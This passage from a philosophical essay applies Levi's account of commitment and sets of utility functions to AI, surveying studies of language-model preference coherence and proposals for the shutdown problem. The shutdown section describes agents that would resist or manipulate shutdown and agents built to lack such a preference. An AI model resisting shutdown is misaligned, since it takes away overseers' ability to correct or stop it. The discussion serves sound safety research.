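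Levi responded that someone who finds her beliefs inconsistent must give some of them up. An inconsistent set of beliefs gives no guidance about which to give up, and Olsson reports that Levi came to treat giving them up as routine rather than as something to deliberate about. This is a plausible way for the graduate to deal with a conflict she has found, but her commitments shouldn't be useless before she finds it. So it is better to attribute sets to people for particular ranges of choices, in which their convictions are consistent, than to assume that each person has one set covering all choices.

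### Whether commitments affect or explain what people do

Levi distinguished commitment from performance partly to answer philosophers such as W. V. Quine, who thought of beliefs as dispositions caused by outside stimulation. If we have no control over our beliefs, there is little point in asking us to justify changing them. Levi replied that we can control our commitments, even if we can't always control whether we live up to them.

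Olsson objects that a theory of how to change commitments is empty unless undertaking a commitment makes a person at least somewhat more likely to carry it out. Quine's supporters would probably deny that deciding to believe something has this effect, so Levi's reply partly assumes what they reject. The objection applies equally to values. If the graduate decides to stop caring about financial security, but the decision has no tendency to change which jobs she applies for, what she says about them or which choices she regrets, it is hard to see what she has decided.

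Levi had already accepted something close to Olsson's condition. According to Hinzen, Levi's 1997 book holds that commitment without performance is "empty", because we must be able to see a rational agent as trying to fulfil her commitments, and that performance without commitment is "blind", because we understand her actions by seeing them as such attempts. This doesn't answer Quine's supporters, because it doesn't show that people do try to fulfil their commitments. But the condition isn't very demanding, since the graduate can meet it without choosing the toss the first time someone offers it, as long as seeing the calculation would make her more likely to choose it next time.

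This gives dispositions a larger role than Levi seems to. Levi insists that a commitment about how to revise one's probabilities is "not a disposition at all", and presumably thinks the same of commitments about values. We can agree that being committed to the toss is different from being disposed to choose it, but still require some disposition to correct oneself. Without one, we would have no reason to say that the graduate had fallen short of her commitments rather than never had them.

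Hinzen objects that Levi's view doesn't explain why people act as they do. Levi regards principles of rationality as standards for judging and improving our conduct, because they are false as descriptions of it. Hinzen prefers the linguist's distinction between competence and performance. The rules of English grammar allow sentences of any length, but we lose track of very long ones because our memory is limited. The rules still help explain how we speak. Similarly, people might have a natural competence in reasoning that affects their choices but competes with memory, emotion and other influences. We could then explain their mistakes without mentioning norms.

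These views make different claims about the graduate. Suppose she turns down the toss. If she has a competence for comparing risky options and was just tired, she should do better with rest, or with a pencil and paper. If no part of her mind makes such comparisons, she lacks the competence. On Levi's view, she may still be committed to preferring the toss because of what she accepts. Levi's claim requires less of her psychology, so it is more likely to be true of ordinary people, but it also explains less of what they do.

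Levi doesn't regard this as a defect. He compares the state in which a person fulfills all her commitments to an equilibrium in economics or thermodynamics. By comparing her actual conduct with this state, we can see what she needs to improve. He also argues against replacing the standard with one that real people can meet. However far we lower it, some situations will be too complex or stressful for people to meet it, and we would have to keep lowering it until nothing of interest was left. Hinzen accepts this argument but still wants an explanation of human action.

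A set of utility functions can explain a little even on Levi's view. It may not predict that the graduate will choose the toss, but if she is disposed to correct herself, it helps to explain why she later regrets turning it down but doesn't regret choosing law over music. This explanation works only if her commitments have some effect on what she does, so anyone who offers it must meet Olsson's condition as well.

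Levi also counts institutions as agents, and Hinzen complains that this leaves nothing distinctively human about the mind. Suppose a university committee adopts two permissible ways of ranking research projects and a rule for evaluating risky ones. Its rules may commit it to preferring one uncertain project to another, although no member has compared them and the committee has no brain in which to represent a utility function. If it chooses the other project but reverses its decision when someone points out the conflict, its rules and its readiness to correct itself are good evidence of the commitment. Hinzen is right that this tells us little about human psychology, but Levi's claim that an agent can be committed to a set without representing it doesn't depend on any feature unique to human minds.

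## Whether artificial agents have such commitments

If a committee can be committed to a set of utility functions through its rules and its readiness to correct itself, perhaps a machine can be too. We should distinguish three cases. An engineer may build a system that stores several utility functions. Training may produce a system that chooses as if it had several, although nobody wrote them down. Or we may be able to hold a system to a set, so that some of its choices count as mistakes by its own standards. Storing the functions is neither necessary nor sufficient for commitment, since the graduate is committed to a set she doesn't store, and a spreadsheet can store both her functions without being committed to anything.

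### A system that stores several functions

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how a robot could learn several utility functions from a human. The human marks every option she finds acceptable on each menu. In one illustration, she has two utility functions hidden from the robot, and she rejects one of a pair of options only if the other is better according to both functions. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible pairs of functions and updates it as it observes her choices. After 100 choices, it has recovered both functions, up to changes that leave each function's ranking the same.

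Those changes matter under risk, because the graduate's rankings of the jobs don't determine her attitude to a coin toss between them. The robot would also have to observe her choices among lotteries to predict that attitude.

Benavoli and colleagues want robots to learn sets of utility functions because of a problem about when a robot should defer to a human. In their model, a robot can carry out a new action, do nothing, or let the human decide whether the action goes ahead. If she always chooses what is better for her, deferring is never worse for her than the alternatives. But suppose the robot is sure that the action is worth 0.6 to her and doing nothing is worth 0.4, and it expects her to decide at random. Deferring is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot does better by acting at once. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot will remain under an error-prone human's supervision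 only if it accounts for its uncertainty about her utilities.

They also prove that a human who must choose between incomparable options will look error-prone, because she may choose differently on different occasions. A robot that assumes complete preferences can therefore mistake her unresolved values for errors, which gives it less reason to defer to her.

The functions in this robot's memory describe the human's values. The robot's own objective is to satisfy her preferences, whatever they are, so it can store these functions without being committed to them.

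### A system that chooses as if it had them

Developers can also train a system to choose in a certain way without storing a utility function in it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter language model. They picked two levels of risk aversion, used a formula to calculate how likely an agent at each level should be to choose one portfolio over another, and trained the model to match those probabilities. Its later choices closely matched both targets. The procedure doesn't require the finished model to contain the formula.

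A developer could use the same method to train a model to choose only law or music from the three jobs in the first version of the graduate's choice. But a model that always chose law would do perfectly in this training, and we can't tell from a model's dispositions to choose whether it is committed to both functions or only one.

### Conditions for holding a system to its values

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein 2026) proposes a test for commitment that doesn't require finding beliefs or desires inside a system. We choose a goal, identify constraints on the system's performance, such as limited memory or misleading information in its instructions, and then tighten or relax one of them. If the system keeps doing as well as its constraints allow, changing its method when it has to, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity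 towards the goal.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for commitment to the goal. It is necessary because a system that gives up as soon as the task becomes harder has at most a "flimsy aspiration". It is sufficient because being committed to a goal means persisting through setbacks and improving when possible, which a system with this capacity does.

Commitments of this kind come in degrees. One system is more strongly committed than another if the conditions under which it breaks its commitment are some, but not all, of those under which the other does. This ordering is incomplete. If one vegan eats meat only when a restaurant has nothing else, and another eats it only to avoid offending a host, neither is more committed by this definition.

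Fleig-Goldstein concludes that current language models have real but limited commitments. GPT-3 would often agree with a user who insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, but GPT-4 kept to the right answer, and Fleig-Goldstein counts this as a limited commitment to norms of rationality. The evidence against such commitments includes image generators that, when asked for a room with no elephant, draw an elephant, apologise and draw another. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster that fetched and ordered its own bread would be committed to toasting, but only weakly.

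Levi is just as liberal about what an agent can be made of and, as Hinzen notes, counts even governments as agents. But for Levi, an agent's commitments can far exceed its abilities, whereas Fleig-Goldstein uses an agent's failures to work out what it is committed to and how strongly. Suppose two vegans both eat meat when starving on an island. If training in self-control would have led the first to refuse, the first had a limited commitment to never eating meat. If no such training would have changed the second's behaviour, the second was committed only to avoiding meat unless it was needed to survive.

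This is close to Levi's idea of therapy, and it satisfies Olsson's demand that a commitment make some difference to what an agent does. It works less well for sets of utility functions. Suppose we test whether a system has the goal of choosing only options that are best on at least one of the graduate's functions. A system that always maximised the first function would achieve this goal under any pressure, so it would pass the test for commitment to the set, even though it might treat every choice of music as an error.

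It can also be unclear what has the commitment. A committee keeps minutes that its members can consult the next year, but a language model may accept two evaluations in one conversation and only one of them in the next. If so, it would be more accurate to attribute a commitment to the model in a particular conversation than to the model in general.

### What forced choices leave out

Most evidence about what language models value comes from forced choices between two options. Mazeika and colleagues established the usual method in *Utility engineering* (2025). According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), Mazeika and colleagues presented language models with pairs of outcomes from a list of 510, fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and argued that larger models have more coherent values. The fitted model adds random noise to each outcome's utility and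 assumes that the language model chooses the outcome with the higher total.

Later studies confirmed that such functions fit well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models in four areas, such as which country's citizens to save and which policies to adopt. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between portfolios and scored them on several axioms of rational choice. Most came close to a perfect score for completeness, and the lowest score for transitivity was 0.857 out of 1.

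But the completeness score measures only how reliably a model answers with one of the letters on offer. If the graduate had to answer "law" or "music" and tossed a coin each time, she would score 1. When the two portfolios on a menu were identical, nine of the twelve models still gave one letter, on average, more than 95 per cent of the two letters' combined probability. A firm choice is therefore not good evidence of a preference.

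A forced choice therefore doesn't show whether an agent prefers an option or merely picked it. But forced choices can still leave some evidence of incomparability. Suppose an interviewer makes the graduate choose between each pair of jobs many times, and she tosses a coin whenever her two utility functions rank the pair differently.

| Choice | How often she takes the first |
|---|---|
| Law⁺ or law | Always |
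| Law or music | Half the time |
| Law⁺ or music | Half the time |

No single utility function with independent noise could produce this record. If she takes law over music at least half the time, law's utility must be at least as high as music's. She should then take law⁺ over music at least as often as she takes law⁺ over law, which she always does. Statisticians call this condition strong stochastic transitivity. As in the small-improvement argument, the improved job is needed because a single utility function could account for the choices between law and music alone.

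### Mixtures of rankings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used this condition to test seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings.

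In nearly every case, the models violated the condition more often than any single ranking with independent noise would allow. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations persisted when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately.

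They then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each comparison, it picks one ranking at random, with fixed probabilities, and chooses according to that ranking with some noise. This mixture usually predicted omitted pairs at least as well as a single ranking, and it did best on the moral and half-life tasks. The effective number of rankings is 1 if one ranking has all the probability, and it rises as the probability is spread more evenly. These are the results for four of the models.

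| | Moral choices | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The numbers near 5 are doubtful, because the method reliably recovered up to four rankings from artificial data but did worse with five. The last row is a more serious problem. Gemma 4 31B also violated strong stochastic transitivity on both tasks, yet the fitted mixture needed only one ranking for each, so it doesn't explain the violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture from noise correlated across items.

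Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found less support for mixtures in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five widely used models which of two moral violations was worse. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, which differed in the severity of the violations and the order of presentation. Of the 60 sets across the five models, 36 fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the model picked the higher-ranked violation as worse at least half the time. Only 8 fitted a single ranking when the threshold was raised to nine tenths, and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings.

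A model's choices can fit one ranking but not a mixture of several, because a mixture limits how the probabilities can combine. Suppose a model chooses X over Y, and Y over Z, 95 per cent of the time each. In a mixture, rankings that put Y above X can have at most 5 per cent of the weight, and so can rankings that put Z above Y. At least 90 per cent must therefore be on rankings that put X first and Z last. If the model chooses X over Z only 55 per cent of the time, no mixture fits. The single ranking of X over Y over Z still fits in the weak sense that the model chooses the higher-ranked option more than half the time in each pair.

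When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a mixture. One of these four, Gemini, had not fitted a mixture on any individual set, so pooling its answers had created a structure that the separate answers lacked. Pooling is a concern for Chawla and colleagues' results too. They checked for violations within each wording and order, but their mixture model doesn't account for either, so some of its rankings may reflect different ways of asking the question.

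### Why a mixture is not a set

Even if a mixture of rankings described a model's choices perfectly, this wouldn't show that the model permits several rankings. A mixture gives the probability of each answer, and whenever a ranking is in use, that ranking alone determines which answer is right. A set of permissible rankings implies that more than one answer is permissible on the same occasion, and it doesn't give their probabilities.

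The difference can show up in choices. The graduate's set permits her to always choose law over music, music over law⁺, and law⁺ over law. No mixture of rankings could make her always choose this way, because every ranking conflicts with at least one of the three choices. But her coin-tossing record is exactly what we would expect from a mixture that used each of her functions half the time.

There is also evidence that mixtures can arise without any conflict of values. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, which together had 41 per cent of the weight, placed it third among the 50 cities, while the ranking with the most weight placed it forty-first. The model has picked up conflicting information about Denver, and different comparisons bring out different parts of it. This doesn't mean that the model permits two populations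 for the city.

Chawla and colleagues call the factual mixtures "structured confusion" and interpret the moral ones as a sign of plural values. But both show the same statistical pattern, so only the subject matter supports interpreting them differently. A model could be as confused about whom a car should hit as it is about Denver. It could also have absorbed many people's opinions without taking the position that several of them are acceptable. Human answers to the same moral questions also produced a mixture, with 59, 26 and 15 per cent of the weight on three rankings. This may only show that different people gave different answers.

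The study also leaves out some of the most relevant evidence. Chawla and colleagues report that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases or say they are picking at random. The researchers discarded answers that didn't name an option and treated random picks as coin flips. If a model did permit both options, we would expect that to show in its refusals and announced random picks.

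### Better options and different questions

Ajayi and colleagues ran an experiment close to the small-improvement argument. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier list, wrote three worse and three better variants of each, and had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives. If a model has one utility function, improving an option should never make the model choose it less often. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences met this standard, although the models picked the better of two versions 97.3 per cent of the time when comparing them directly.

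The test is strict because one small reversal fails a sequence. This is partly why these results are compatible with the high accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman report. When most pairs are far apart, a single utility function can predict most choices and still mispredict the close pairs, where incomparability would show.

A set would permit many of the reversals, just as it permits the graduate's cycle. This is weak evidence that the models have one, because a set can permit almost anything except choosing the worse version directly. Some of the reversals also look like errors. When the smallest GPT-5.4 model could reason before answering, the share of sequences that met the standard rose from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. Reasoning may have corrected mistakes, but it could also have made the model choose more consistently among permissible options.

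Changing the form of a question has similar effects. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked for judgments in dollars. If a model estimates that someone would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, it should also estimate that a $100 price difference would make them equally attractive. The answers often disagreed by large amounts, and no single utility function reproduced them.

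This test assumes that the person's preferences are complete, since it requires a price difference that would make her exactly indifferent. Suppose the first flight is worth between $50 and $150 more to her, depending on the permissible utility function. Then there is no right answer, and a model might reasonably give different figures in reply to different questions. But it might also do so because it is bad at estimating prices, and the study doesn't distinguish these explanations.

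Even a ranking that fits a model's answers very well may have little influence outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In 51.2 per cent of comparisons, judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when they were urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time. If a commitment has to affect what an agent does, these rankings are poor evidence of commitment to either one utility function or several.

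### Agents designed to lack a preference

Thornley proposes deliberately giving artificial agents incomplete preferences. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise the problem, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers the button to be pressed will try to get it pressed. Thornley proved that, under standard assumptions, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The proposed solution is an agent that meets a condition defined in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026): it prefers one history to another only if both have the same length. Such an agent would still prefer doing its task well to doing it badly, but would have no preference between a short history, in which someone shuts it down, and a long one.

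We can describe such an agent with a set of permissible utility functions. Suppose it collects coins in a game that may be short or long. For every number K, positive or negative, the set contains a function that counts the coins and adds K if the game is long. Every function ranks the game with more coins higher when two games have the same length. But for any short game and any long one, some functions rank the short game higher and others rank the long game higher.

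This set permits the agent to resist shutdown. Suppose the agent can finish a short game with five coins, or spend one to prolong the game and finish with four. Prolonging the game is better on every function with K above 1, so both maximality and E-admissibility permit it. Without the preference, the agent is no longer required to resist shutdown, but it also needs a suitable way of choosing when its functions disagree.

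*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) also train for this. Their agents move around a grid, collect coins and can press buttons that lengthen the game. The reward function is meant to make them useful and neutral. An agent is useful if it collects many coins for the length of game it ends up playing. It is most neutral when it makes every possible length equally likely.

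Equal frequencies could also come from a preference for balance. Unlike an agent that merely lacked a preference, an agent that wanted long and short games to be equally common would have a reason to interfere whenever shutdown was the more likely result. To tell the two apart, we would have to put the agent in a situation where one length was much more likely than the other and see whether it gave anything up to even out the frequencies.

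Benavoli and colleagues solve the shutdown problem differently. They have the agent give obedience to the shutdown instruction absolute priority over its task, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying. The agent can have complete preferences, but they violate continuity, and no set of real-valued utility functions represents them. The same was true of the graduate who used music only to break ties.

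### An experiment to distinguish noise, mixture and set

To find out which of these descriptions fits a language model, we could take two options between which its choices are divided, such as law and music, and an improved version of each that it reliably prefers to the original. The three descriptions lead to different predictions about how it will choose among them.

| Test | One noisy ranking | Random mixture | Permissible set |
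|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between law⁺ and music, and between music⁺ and law | At least one improved job nearly always wins | Choices can remain divided in both cases | Choices can remain divided in both cases |
| List every acceptable job, in many separate conversations | Both, if they are nearly equal | Usually one, but not always the same one | Both, every time |
| Judge a choice of the other job | A near tie or a slip | A mistake, by the ranking in use | Not a mistake |

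The first test needs both improvements, law⁺ and music⁺. Benavoli and colleagues describe a chooser who has a single utility function but can't detect small differences. If music is slightly better than law for this chooser, the chooser may not detect a difference between law⁺ and music. But music⁺ would be better than law by more than the size of the improvement, so the chooser would notice the difference.

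The second test distinguishes a mixture from a set. Researchers should let the model answer "either" or "neither", count refusals instead of discarding them, and analyse each wording and order separately, since pooling the results can create a mixture. If the model selects a new ranking for each answer, as Chawla and colleagues' statistical model assumes, its list of acceptable jobs should vary even within one conversation.

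The third is a version of Helzner's correction test. Its weakness is that a model may have learned to call both sides of any difficult question reasonable, so we should also check what the model does when it acts for someone. If it treats both jobs as acceptable, it shouldn't spend part of a budget to swap one for the other, but it should still swap either for its improved version when this costs nothing.

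Choices among lotteries would then help show which utility functions are in the set. Finally, the researchers should repeat the procedure with pairs of cities, asking which is larger. A model that is unsure which is larger should answer that it doesn't know, rather than that either answer is acceptable. If it calls both answers acceptable for cities as readily as for careers, we can't take its answer about careers as evidence that it permits two ways of evaluating them.
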